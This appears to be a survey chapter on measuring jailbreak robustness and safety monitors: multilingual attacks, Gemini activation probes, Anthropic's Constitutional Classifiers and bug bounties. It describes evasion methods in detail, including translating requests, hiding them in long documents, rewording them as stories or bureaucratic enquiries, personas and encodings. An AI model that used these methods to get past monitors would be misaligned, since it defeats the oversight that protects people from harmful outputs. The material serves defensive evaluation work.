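The model needs more safety training in language A. The same kind of training in language B would be largely wasted, and someone who speaks that language should first check the translation of the tenth prompt. If the translation is wrong, the test needs correcting and the model may be fine. If it is right, the model needs training examples on that prompt's topic in language B. Using language A also makes every attack slightly easier, while using language B helps only attackers who want an answer to the tenth prompt.

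### Least safe in English

The prompts came from MultiJail, Deng and colleagues' set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from five companies at up to four settings for how randomly the model picks its words, for a total of 61 configurations. They ran each prompt ten times in each language and configuration, which produced about 1.9 million responses, and used GPT-5.2 as the judge. On a sample of 300 responses, two human evaluators agreed with it 93% and 97% of the time.

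Developers can't assume that a model is least safe in the rarest language. English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 versions of xAI's Grok. Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The team checked whether Grok had failed to understand the other languages, but excluding responses that showed misunderstanding changed its rates by less than one percentage point. Many configurations are the same model at different settings, so the count of 22 overstates the breadth of the evidence. With one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16 models. On a second set of prompts, XSafety, it was the least safe for 22 of 53 configurations.

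Gaps specific to one prompt were most common in the lowest-resource languages. In Javanese, 44% of prompts had a gap larger than the language's general effect, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17–27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps were often in prompts about theft and weapons, but this result depends heavily on a single request to hot-wire a car, which accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps. Some translations also changed a prompt's meaning, so a model that answers them has not been jailbroken in any useful sense. The Bengali version of the hot-wiring request is about how to warm a car, and the Chinese version of a question about drugging someone's drink is about secretly drinking it.

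Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found notable problems in 11% of the translations they checked. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the gaps, so mistranslation accounts for some extreme cases but not the general pattern. Among 30 well-translated prompts with extreme gaps, the native speakers thought 12 involved a cultural mismatch, such as a request for someone's US Social Security number.

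Some prompts were not clearly harmful even in English. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as open to a harmless reading, and one was a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. The test counts a refusal of such a prompt as safe, so a model that refused every request would get the highest possible robustness score.

### How well the model fits

To test the equation, the team hid a random fifth of the results and predicted them. The AUC (0.5 for random guessing, 1 for perfect prediction) was 0.94. Without the prompt-specific gaps it was 0.89, the same as for a simple table of how often models had refused each prompt in each language. When the team hid a whole language, the equation's AUC was 0.875, compared with 0.70 for the best simple alternative, each model's overall refusal rate. But when the team hid all the models from one company, the simple table predicted better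 than the equation, with an AUC of 0.863 against 0.834. A developer with no results for a new model would therefore learn more from how other models did on the same prompts than from the equation.

The individual gaps are less certain than the overall fit. Zhang and colleagues refitted the equation using each of the other nine languages as the reference instead of English, and listed the 100 largest gaps each time. On average, any two lists shared only about 55 entries. The reversal held up better, since English was the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations whichever reference they used.

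### Monitors tested on the same prompts

A monitor is weak in a language if it catches fewer requests in that language than equivalent requests in other languages. The catch rate for a language can also be low because the test prompts in that language have content that would be hard to catch in any language. Translating one set of prompts into every language helps to distinguish the two cases, since the requests are then the same in each language.

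Jiang, Xu and colleagues did this in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026), using 30 jailbreaks and 30 harmless prompts in English and ten low-resource languages, including Bengali, Burmese and Swahili. They checked the translations by hand. The table pools all 11 languages. Its false positive rates are calculated from the published catch rates and precision (the share of flags that are correct). MLJailDe is the team's own small classifier.

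| Monitor | Catch rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked to judge the prompt | 100% | 17% |
| GPT-5, asked to judge the prompt | 99.7% | 9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 52.7% | 3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 28.5% | 1.5% |
| MLJailDe, trained in English only | 10.6% | 0.3% |
| MLJailDe, trained in all 11 languages | 97.3% | 0.3% |

The English-only version caught 35 of the 330 jailbreaks. Even if all 35 were in other languages, it caught less than 12% of the non-English jailbreaks. Its precision was still 97%, because it flagged so little. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that several other guard models also keep their precision high by rarely flagging anything outside English.

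Training in many languages fixed most of the problem, even for languages left out. When the team removed one language at a time from the training data, MLJailDe still caught at least 93% of jailbreaks in the missing language for nine of the ten languages, and 25 of 30 for the tenth, Burmese. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) also reports consistent results in languages absent from its training data, such as Vietnamese and Russian.

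The extra training data must include harmless prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model for 46 languages that was at first trained with translations of only the harmful prompts. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. It would have scored very well on a test containing only harmful Chinese prompts. The paper also reports that the model used to check translations rejected 29 of 30 accurate ones in Amharic, so a test's quality control can also be unreliable in some languages.

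The way a prompt is worded can lower a catch rate even when the languages stay the same. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts in 13 language settings that broke local AI rules, then rewrote them as professional or bureaucratic enquiries. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 44% of the original prompts and 4% of the rewritten ones. More training in those languages would not necessarily help, because the wording caused most of the fall. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which the team also gave the relevant rule, caught 94% of the original prompts and 72% of the rewritten ones.

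An attacker can exploit a low catch rate whatever its cause, as long as the prompts are really harmful, but the developer needs to know the cause to choose a fix.

### Changing only the language of the request

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, kept even more of the test constant. They studied 19 monitors that check each of an AI agent's steps before the agent takes it. In 1,220 recorded steps, 352 of them unsafe, they translated the user's request and left everything else unchanged, including the agent's reasoning and actions. The table shows four of the monitors.

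| Monitor | Catch rate: English | German | Amharic | False positive rate: English | German | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| TS-Guard | 89.2% | 86.6% | 89.5% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 8.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 97.7% | 97.7% | 99.4% | 33.8% | 38.5% | 38.8% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.0% | 50.9% | 46.6% | 17.2% | 16.5% | 15.8% |

Nemotron Nano missed more attacks in Amharic, while the larger Nemotron model blocked more harmless steps. Gemini's verdicts stayed the same even when the team removed the request, so it was judging from the agent's actions and the rest of the record. The changes are small compared with those in Jiang and colleagues' test, probably because most of what the monitors read was still in English. The attacks in this kind of test are usually prompt injections, and the user is innocent, so the results don't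 show how well these monitors would catch a harmful request in Amharic.

Some of the variation was noise, since TS-Guard changed 4.5% of its verdicts when the team altered only the spacing of the English request. Other changes came from single requests, such as a question about hotels in Paris that, in Turkish, raised the share of steps TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%. A developer who saw only the Turkish average might lower the monitor's sensitivity for the whole language, even though most of the requests caused no such increase.

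Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest translating requests into English before the monitor reads them, but did not test this. Translation could introduce errors like those found in MultiJail. If "hot-wiring a car" were translated as "warming a car", the monitor would receive a harmless question while the model answered the original.

### What an attacker gains by translating

A language in which the monitor is weak helps an attacker only if the answers he gets in it are useful, as with any other disguise. Against Grok, an attacker would on average have done worse by switching from English to another language.

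An attacker doesn't need to speak the language. Deng and colleagues found that machine-translated prompts led to unsafe answers 11.15% of the time, compared with 10.19% for human translations. Translation quality can still matter, though. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that automated jailbreaks succeeded more often where the translation was better.

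Jiang and colleagues' training data give a rough idea of how many jailbreaks an attacker loses by translating them. The team translated 270 English jailbreaks into each of the ten languages, with three attempts per prompt. They kept a translation only if it was accurate and the model's answer, translated back into English, was still harmful. The published shares imply that 31% to 41% of the jailbreaks passed, depending on the language. Harmless prompts went through a similar check and 59% to 80% passed, so translation errors probably explain part of the loss. They did not run the same check on the English originals, some of which might also have failed.

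A harmful answer may also be wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this by making models refuse questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology, and then jailbreaking them. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

$$\frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{original accuracy}}.$$

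"The Jailbreak Tax" measures how much accuracy a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak. It tested eight kinds of attack, including translation into Chinese, Serbian and Swahili. The loss ranged from almost nothing for an attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance to 92% for one that repeatedly rewrites the question. A good translation preserves the question's meaning, so the loss from translation probably depends mostly on how well the model works in that language. If so, translation will become more useful to attackers as models improve in rare languages, unless monitors improve in those languages too.

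Zhang and colleagues found that models' responses to the same prompt varied more from run to run in low-resource languages than in English, so retrying may also help an attacker more in those languages.

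## Google's probes for Gemini: nine error rates for one monitor

An attacker can also leave his request in plain English and hide it in a long document. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by a team at Google DeepMind, deals largely with this problem. The team wanted a monitor that used little compute to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. Simple probes trained on short prompts missed nearly all such requests in long ones. The team tried several fixes and published nine error rates for each monitor. Google drew on the findings for the probes it now runs on live versions of Gemini.

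### From activations to a score

As Gemini reads a prompt, it computes a list of activations for every token at each of its layers. The probes in this study take the lists from one layer in the middle of the model. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to give the token a score. If $x_j$ is the list for token $j$ and $w$ is the list of weights, a prompt of $n$ tokens gets the average score

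$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j.$$

The probe adds a constant, converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and flags the prompt if that number is above the threshold. Training adjusts the weights so that known attacks score high and harmless prompts score low.

An attention probe uses a weighted average instead. A small neural network first turns each token's activations into a shorter list $y_j$. The probe then gives each token a value $v\cdot y_j$ and an importance $e^{q\cdot y_j}$, where $v$ and $q$ are learned, and computes

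$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot y_j}}.$$

Most of the attention probes in the study add up ten such scores, each with its own $v$ and $q$.

### Why a long input hides a short attack

Suppose every token in a 20-token harmful request scores 4, every harmless token scores −1, and the probe flags anything above 0. The third row of the table is a harmless document in which one token happens to score 4.

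| Input | Average | Maximum | Highest average over 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request in a 50-token prompt | 1.00 | 4 | 4 |
| Same request in a 10,000-token document | −0.99 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless 10,000-token document, one stray token | −1.00 | 4 | −0.5 |

The average catches the request in the short prompt but misses it in the long document, because 9,980 harmless tokens outweigh 20 harmful ones. An attention probe also fails, but at greater lengths than the average does. If it gave each harmful token 100 times the weight of a harmless one, the request would score 0.43 in a document of 5,000 tokens but −0.17 in one of 10,000.

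The team's first fix, called MultiMax, replaces the average with the maximum, so a document's length no longer lowers the score. But a longer document has more tokens that could set off a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, independently of the others, a probe using the maximum would flag 0.1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens and 59% of those with 900,000 tokens. The second fix takes an attention-weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest. A single high-scoring token then matters less, while a harmful request of ordinary length still fills a whole stretch.

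Guard models that read text have the same weakness. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guard-model setups on harmful passages hidden in harmless Wikipedia text. The average catch rate fell from 76% at about 250 words to 25% at about 32,000. When copies of the harmful passage filled the same lengths, the rate fell only from 85% to 68%, so dilution lowered it more than length itself. Splitting the text into chunks and checking them separately partly restored the catch rate.

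As another remedy, Alfano and colleagues gave their probe for Beam a running memory that it updates at every token. They trained the probe on long sessions with a label for each passage. At the looser threshold, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 10.8% of harmless ones, compared with 88.4% and 16.7% for an attention probe. Probes of the same design trained with only one label per session were slightly better at recognising harmful sessions but much worse at finding the harmful part.

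### What the nine rates measure

Four of the nine are false positive rates and five are miss rates. The team used different kinds of data for training, setting the threshold and testing, and no prompt appeared in more than one of the three.

| Slice | Test cases | Used in training | Used to set the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | 33,132 | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary long prompts | 812 | No | No |
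| Harmless security questions, short | 149 | Yes | No |
| Harmless security conversations | 61 | Yes | No |
| Short attacks | 431 | Yes | Yes |
| Long attacks | 231 | No | No |
| Attacks over several turns | 259 | Yes | No |
| Known jailbreaks | 17,108 | No | No |
| Automated red teaming | 431 | No | No |

(For three kinds of attack the paper lists larger test sets, but most of its published percentages fit only the counts shown here.)

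The ordinary long prompts are coding requests padded with related public code, and they average over 900,000 tokens. For the long attacks, the team put a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. The harmless security questions, such as how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax worked, resemble attacks. The jailbreaks apply publicly known tricks to the short attacks. For the red-team set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as part of a story.

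The team left long prompts out of training because including them made training 22 times as expensive. Leaving them out also made the test more informative, because it shows how well each design works on a kind of prompt it was not trained on. The team also set the threshold on ordinary short prompts unrelated to coding but tested on short coding prompts.

### The results by slice

The table gives false positive rates in its first four rows and miss rates in the next five. "Rolling" is the probe that keeps the highest ten-token average, which the team chose for its further experiments. Flash and Pro are Gemini models given a written instruction to classify the prompt.

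| Slice | Flash | Pro | Linear | Attention | Attention, trained on long prompts | MultiMax | Rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 7.8% | 1.2% |
| Security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 7.0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Security conversations | 19.7% | 13.1% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% | 3.3% | 11.5% |
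| Short attacks | 8.6% | 16.0% | 13.7% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 15.3% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 6.1% | 13.4% | 99.1% | 87.9% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Attacks over several turns | 13.5% | 20.8% | 63.3% | 35.9% | 29.3% | 30.5% | 26.3% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 10.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Automated red teaming | 20.6% | 33.9% | 47.6% | 43.4% | 35.5% | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Weighted error | 2.04% | 2.21% | 6.18% | 3.53% | 2.38% | 5.35% | 2.64% |

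Both repairs worked on long attacks. Of 231 such attacks, the linear probe missed 229, the rolling probe 7 and MultiMax 1. But MultiMax also wrongly flagged 63 of the 812 ordinary long prompts, as would be expected if stray tokens can trigger a flag. Dilution also affects language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, missed 55% of long attacks.

All the probes in the table did worse than Flash on attacks spread over several turns. The training data included only 41 such attacks and 1,928 short ones, so this gap might shrink with more examples. No monitor was best in every slice. Alfano and colleagues found the same in a later comparison. Their probe caught more harmful passages in long sessions than three language models did, but the language models judged isolated requests better when few false alarms were allowed.

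Some of these differences could be due to chance. With 231 long attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 1.5–6.1% for the rolling probe and 3.6–9.9% for Flash, so the test doesn't settle which is better at catching them. With 61 harmless security conversations, the rolling probe's false positive rate could be from 6% to 22%. The difference on red-team prompts is clearer, with intervals of 38–47% for the rolling probe and 17–25% for Flash. Many of the 17,108 jailbreaks are versions of the same requests, so the results on them are less certain than the sample size suggests.

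Training is a second source of uncertainty, because it starts from random values and each run produces a slightly different probe. The team trained 100 versions of each design and kept the one that did best on the validation data, which they also used to set the threshold. By resampling these runs, they estimated that the rolling probe would have a lower weighted error than the plain attention probe more than 99.6% of the time. It would beat a design found by AlphaEvolve, Google's automated program search, only 51% of the time.

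### How the weights decide the ranking

The team ranked the monitors by the weighted error in the table's last row, and used the same formula on the validation data to set the probes' thresholds. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so false alarms on ordinary prompts got a weight of 50. Misses got a weight of 5 and false alarms on security questions a weight of 2. The published figures match these weights if each kind of error is averaged first:

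$$E = \frac{50\,F_{\text{ordinary}} + 2\,F_{\text{security}} + 5\,M}{57}.$$

Here $F_{\text{ordinary}}$ and $F_{\text{security}}$ are averages of two false positive rates each, and $M$ is the average of the five miss rates. For Flash, this gives $(50 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 16.9 + 5 \times 11.5)/57$, or 2.04%. (As written in the paper, the formula instead applies a weight to each of the nine rates separately. That would give misses more influence and move Pro from second place to fourth.)

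One percentage point on either false positive rate for ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as 25 points on any single miss rate. A few false positives in one small slice of the data can also decide the comparison. Flash flagged six of the 812 ordinary long prompts, and the uncertainty in that count accounts for more than half of the sampling variance in its weighted error. The 95% confidence interval for that error is roughly 1.7% to 2.4%. The paper describes one probe as better than all the language models, but its results table puts Flash and Pro ahead of every probe. Given the error bars, the order at the top is doubtful.

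An earlier version of the study gave misses a weight of 1. The team raised the weight after seeing extremely high miss rates, but also published the earlier results. The table compares ranks among the 15 monitors that the team scored with both weights.

| Monitor | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flash | 2.04% (1st) | 1.32% (8th) |
| Pro | 2.21% (2nd) | 0.94% (4th) |
| Rolling probe | 2.64% (5th) | 0.88% (2nd) |
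| Attention probe | 3.53% (8th) | 0.94% (3rd) |

Flash fell from first to eighth even though its verdicts were the same in both rankings. The new weights also changed the probes' thresholds. At its new threshold, the attention probe missed 92% of long attacks but still ranked third because it flagged almost no ordinary prompts. A company that relied on that ranking alone could have deployed a monitor that is easy to evade with a long document.

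Even if false alarms are ignored, the ranking depends on how catch rates are summarized. The pooled catch rate is about 96% for the rolling probe and 91% for Flash, but it mostly reflects known jailbreaks, which make up 93% of the attacks in the test. Flash leads by 88% to 83% if the five kinds of attack count equally, and by 79% to 58% on worst-slice catch rate. A ranking by worst slice also needs a limit on false alarms, because the MultiMax variant with the study's best worst-slice catch rate, 92%, flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts.

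### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

The rolling probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models, so the team combined it with Flash, using two thresholds. The probe passes prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one, and Flash classifies the rest.

This combination had a lower weighted error than either Flash or the probe alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost of sending everything to Flash. The paper says in one place that 8% of prompts go to Flash and in another that about 3% do. Sending a random 8% would have produced an error of about 2.6%, barely better than the probe alone, so the gain came from sending the cases where the probe was unsure. But the confidence intervals for most of the combinations overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

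To find the thresholds, the team started by sending every prompt to the language model. They then reassigned prompts to the probe, working inward from the two ends of its score range and each time choosing the end that added less error per language-model call saved. The error sometimes fell, because the probe was right about some prompts that the language model got wrong. To meet an exact budget, a developer may have to switch at random between two pairs of thresholds, but an attacker could exploit this by resubmitting a prompt until they got the more lenient pair. The setting with the lowest error doesn't require random switching.

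Others had already used probes in this way. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model and worked as a first stage. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes a system that sends the probe's most uncertain cases to a language model and averages the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's later two-stage system, in which the second classifier reads only what the first one flags, reduced computing overhead by a factor of 5.4. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring that starts with probes and then uses a model-based reviewer.

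In any such chain, the second monitor can't catch what the first one lets through. The Gemini study reports only a combined error for its two-stage system, so it is unclear how much of Flash's advantage on red-team prompts the system keeps.

### Long inputs repaired, attackers still getting through

The rolling probe missed 3.0% of long attacks, compared with 87.9% for the plain attention probe. The two probes differed little on automated red teaming, where the rolling probe missed 42.5% and the plain probe 43.4%, and both missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks. Replacing the ten-token averages with single-token maximums in the trained rolling probe lowered the red-team miss rate to 23.0%, but this version's results varied much more between training runs. With misses weighted 1 and a stricter threshold, it missed 53.1%. The team concluded that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success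 of adaptive attacks, and cited research arguing that doing so may be impossible.

The automated attacker was not especially good at adapting. In a separate experiment on 100 harmful requests, it had up to ten rounds per request, with feedback after each on whether it had evaded the monitor and whether Gemini's answer was harmful. To prevent the attacker from succeeding by making a request harmless, a rewrite counted only if the answer was at least as harmful as the answer a Gemini model without safety training gave to the original request.

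The feedback did not help the attacker, since ten independent first attempts would have succeeded more often than ten rounds of learning. Using AlphaEvolve to improve the attacker's instructions raised its success rate on a single attempt from 20% to 26%. A person who learned from failures might do better, so 42.5% is not necessarily the highest success rate an attacker could achieve.

The two problems probably responded so differently because dilution comes from how the probe combines its scores. The harmful tokens already scored high, but averaging their scores with those of the other tokens lowered the overall score. A story written to disguise an attack may contain no short passage that scores high, in which case a better way of combining the scores cannot help.

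Improving detection on long inputs still made the monitor harder to evade. An attacker who knew which of the five slices was weakest could get past the attention probe 88% of the time by using a long document. Against the rolling probe, the attacker's best choice is a story, which works 42% of the time. Catching the seven long attacks that the rolling probe still misses would not lower that 42%.

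## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the cost of finding a gap

The five miss rates in the Gemini study cover only the kinds of attack that the team had thought to collect, and the team's improvements did little against attackers who adapted. Attackers can always invent another kind, so some developers instead measure how hard it is to find any gap. They give testers a goal and a reward, let them use any method, and record how long they take to succeed.

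Anthropic has run several such searches, mainly for universal jailbreaks, which are single attack strategies that work on most harmful questions in a domain, such as chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), people without expert training would probably need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months to build such a weapon, so getting one answer would help them less than a strategy that works repeatedly. Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker against people who need only a little help.

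### Training from written rules

Constitutional Classifiers take their name from a constitution, which here means a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In the chemical-weapons example that Sharma and colleagues give, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. The team turns the list into a classifier in four steps:

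1. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover every category on the list, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. The team translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. The language model reads descriptions of jailbreak techniques and generates new attacks, some of them very long or spread over several turns.
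4. The team adds harmless requests from contractors and trains a second language model to tell harmful content from harmless.

The output classifier estimates after every token whether the full answer will turn out to be harmful, so the system can stop an answer partway through. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the list and generates new examples. Without the permitted categories, the classifier blocks too many harmless requests.

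The rules define which subjects are forbidden, and the second and third steps add the disguises. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers generally caught more attacks when the training data included more kinds of disguise. A disguise that the team didn't think of and the language model didn't generate will still be missing from the training data.

### What the percentage showed in January 2025

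Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on synthetic jailbreak prompts, made by applying combinations of known techniques to ten questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, there were 10,000 prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected only by its ordinary safety training, gave harmful answers to 86% of them. With the classifiers, the rate fell to 4.4%. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was within the margin of error for the 5,000 conversations sampled. They also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

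The team had set the thresholds to catch as much as possible of its own jailbreak dataset, within limits on false alarms, which may have made the result look better. The 4.4% is also a rate for single answers, so it doesn't show whether one strategy could get answers to all ten questions. The team checked its own list of disguises and found none that could.

### What the testers found

Anthropic also paid people to attack the classifiers, first in a private bug bounty and then in a public demonstration. A bug bounty offers money to anyone who reports a weakness.

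| | Bug bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Two months, before the January 2025 paper | 3–10 February 2025 |
| Testers | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 who got at least one answer |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242–7,417) | 3,700 |
| Questions | Ten on CBRN weapons | Eight on chemical weapons |
| Testers who got every answer | 0 | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

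The bounty tested a prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for a usable product, so its results do not apply to the system with the 4.4% rate. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Of the 113 reports that testers submitted, nine contained successful answers to more than six of the ten questions. When the team required full detail, no report contained successful answers to more than five.

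The choice of questions affected the result, just as the mix of attacks in a test affects a monitor's catch rate. Only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

Some of the most successful testers exploited the grading rather than the classifiers. They reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or got the model to write very long answers that earned points for incidental detail. One report that at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak relied on a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer. A catch rate calculated from the classifier's flags would not have reflected this fault.

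On a sample of the bounty's prompts, the safety-trained model gave harmful answers to about 14% without classifiers and 0.5% with both classifiers. On the synthetic prompts, the rate without classifiers was 86%. Testers had changed the meaning of many bounty questions to get past the classifiers, so even a model without safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of the sample. The two tests also used different models and different standards for a harmful answer.

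Finding no universal jailbreak doesn't show that none exists. If testers have a constant chance of success per hour and find nothing in $T$ hours, the 95% upper limit on their rate of discovery is about

$$\frac{3}{T},$$

because a higher rate would leave less than a 5% chance of finding nothing. For 4,720 hours, the limit is one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours. It applies only to attackers about as skilled as the testers.

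### Fifty hours or 925

In the public demonstration, nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their strategies to be universal and another to be borderline, because the person who devised it had to give the model part of the answer to the last question.

The four who finished each needed at least 33 hours and averaged 50, but that average excludes everyone who failed. The 339 testers together spent about 3,700 hours, or 925 per finisher. All 13,960 people who tried the demonstration together spent more than 10,000 hours, or over 2,500 per finisher. The 50-hour average is a guide to what a skilled attacker might need, while the larger figures include the effort of the whole crowd, most of whom failed. The crowd still found a universal jailbreak within a week because so many people were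 searching at once.

The demonstration made the search easier than it would be for a real attacker. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon could check an answer only by following it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them as attacks came in. Even so, strategies that worked on one question did not transfer easily to the next. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback, and people who had answered seven questions still needed at least three hours for the eighth.

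The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that the bounty asked only for a universal jailbreak, because a partial one would also have revealed a worrying gap. His objection is strongest for harms that need only one or two answers. For longer projects, Sharma and colleagues use a simple model that gives an attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, because their best tester got six detailed answers out of ten. If the steps are independent, the attacker has only a 0.6% chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a project. But an attacker could retry a failed step or look up the missing details elsewhere, so the real risk could be much higher.

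### Five block rates for one system

In May 2025, Anthropic tested a new version of the classifiers before releasing Claude Opus 4. It reported the share of cases in which they blocked the prompt or the answer.

| Test set | Blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of questions related to weapons | 64.6% |
| VCT, a public test of virology knowledge | 72.3% |
| Anthropic's own trial of planning a biological attack | 100% |
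| 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreaks, 10,000 prompts | 99.7% |
| Successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty | 98.3% |

Anthropic did not expect to block everything in the two public sets, because their writers left out the most dangerous questions. The low rates on those sets are therefore not failures in themselves.

The last row shows how the catch rate on a fixed set of attacks and a search for new attacks can rank two systems differently. The prototype that had survived thousands of hours of testing blocked 93.1% of the bounty attacks, while the new version blocked 98.3%. But testers had developed those attacks against an early version of the system, and they had not yet spent thousands of hours adapting to the new one. Anthropic cautioned that the classifiers it deployed might be less robust than the earlier ones, because they were smaller and had a lower target for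 false alarms.

### The 2026 version

Cunningham and colleagues replaced this design with a two-stage system to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe screens every exchange and passes the most suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a text classifier built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

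The combination works partly because the two monitors make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with a small classifier's let fewer attacks through than using either monitor alone, though the team chose the weights for the average on the test data.

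Cunningham and colleagues then compared four designs. They define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets the model to answer at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table shows how much compute each design uses relative to the oldest one.

| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Traffic refused | Computing cost |
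|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the newest design adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. It also reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper, and the older design in the table refused only 0.073% of live traffic. Compared with that figure, refusals fell by about a third, though the newest design refuses slightly more than the two before it.

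The reduction in computation is much clearer than the gain in security. At the oldest design's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The test conditions also differed, because before testing the last two designs, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions with their grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000.

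The number of queries is also a poor measure of effort, because someone who sends many careless prompts lowers the number of vulnerabilities per query without making the system any safer. Hours are an imperfect measure too, but the two together are more informative. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest design, averaging 114 queries an hour, and the tester who found its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to do so.

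Whether a search finds a jailbreak also depends on who is searching. Bounty testers found no universal jailbreak for the two exchange classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the bounty did, with considerable effort and automated tools. When Cunningham and colleagues published their results in January 2026, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the newest design. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found that a pipeline that stopped a standard attack every time failed 71% of the time against an attack aimed at its parts. Automated attack systems like Anthropic's can search much faster than people, so hours of human testing are best treated as an upper estimate of the time an attacker needs.

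### A price in dollars

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has tried to express the cost of finding a gap in dollars. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, ran the same attacks against the leading models of four companies. They built the attacks from 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources:

- 23 ways to embed a harmful request, such as a gap to fill in a made-up technical manual;
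- 21 additions, such as a persona or a false claim of authority;
- 17 transformations, such as an encoding or a picture of the text;
- 6 fixed follow-up messages.

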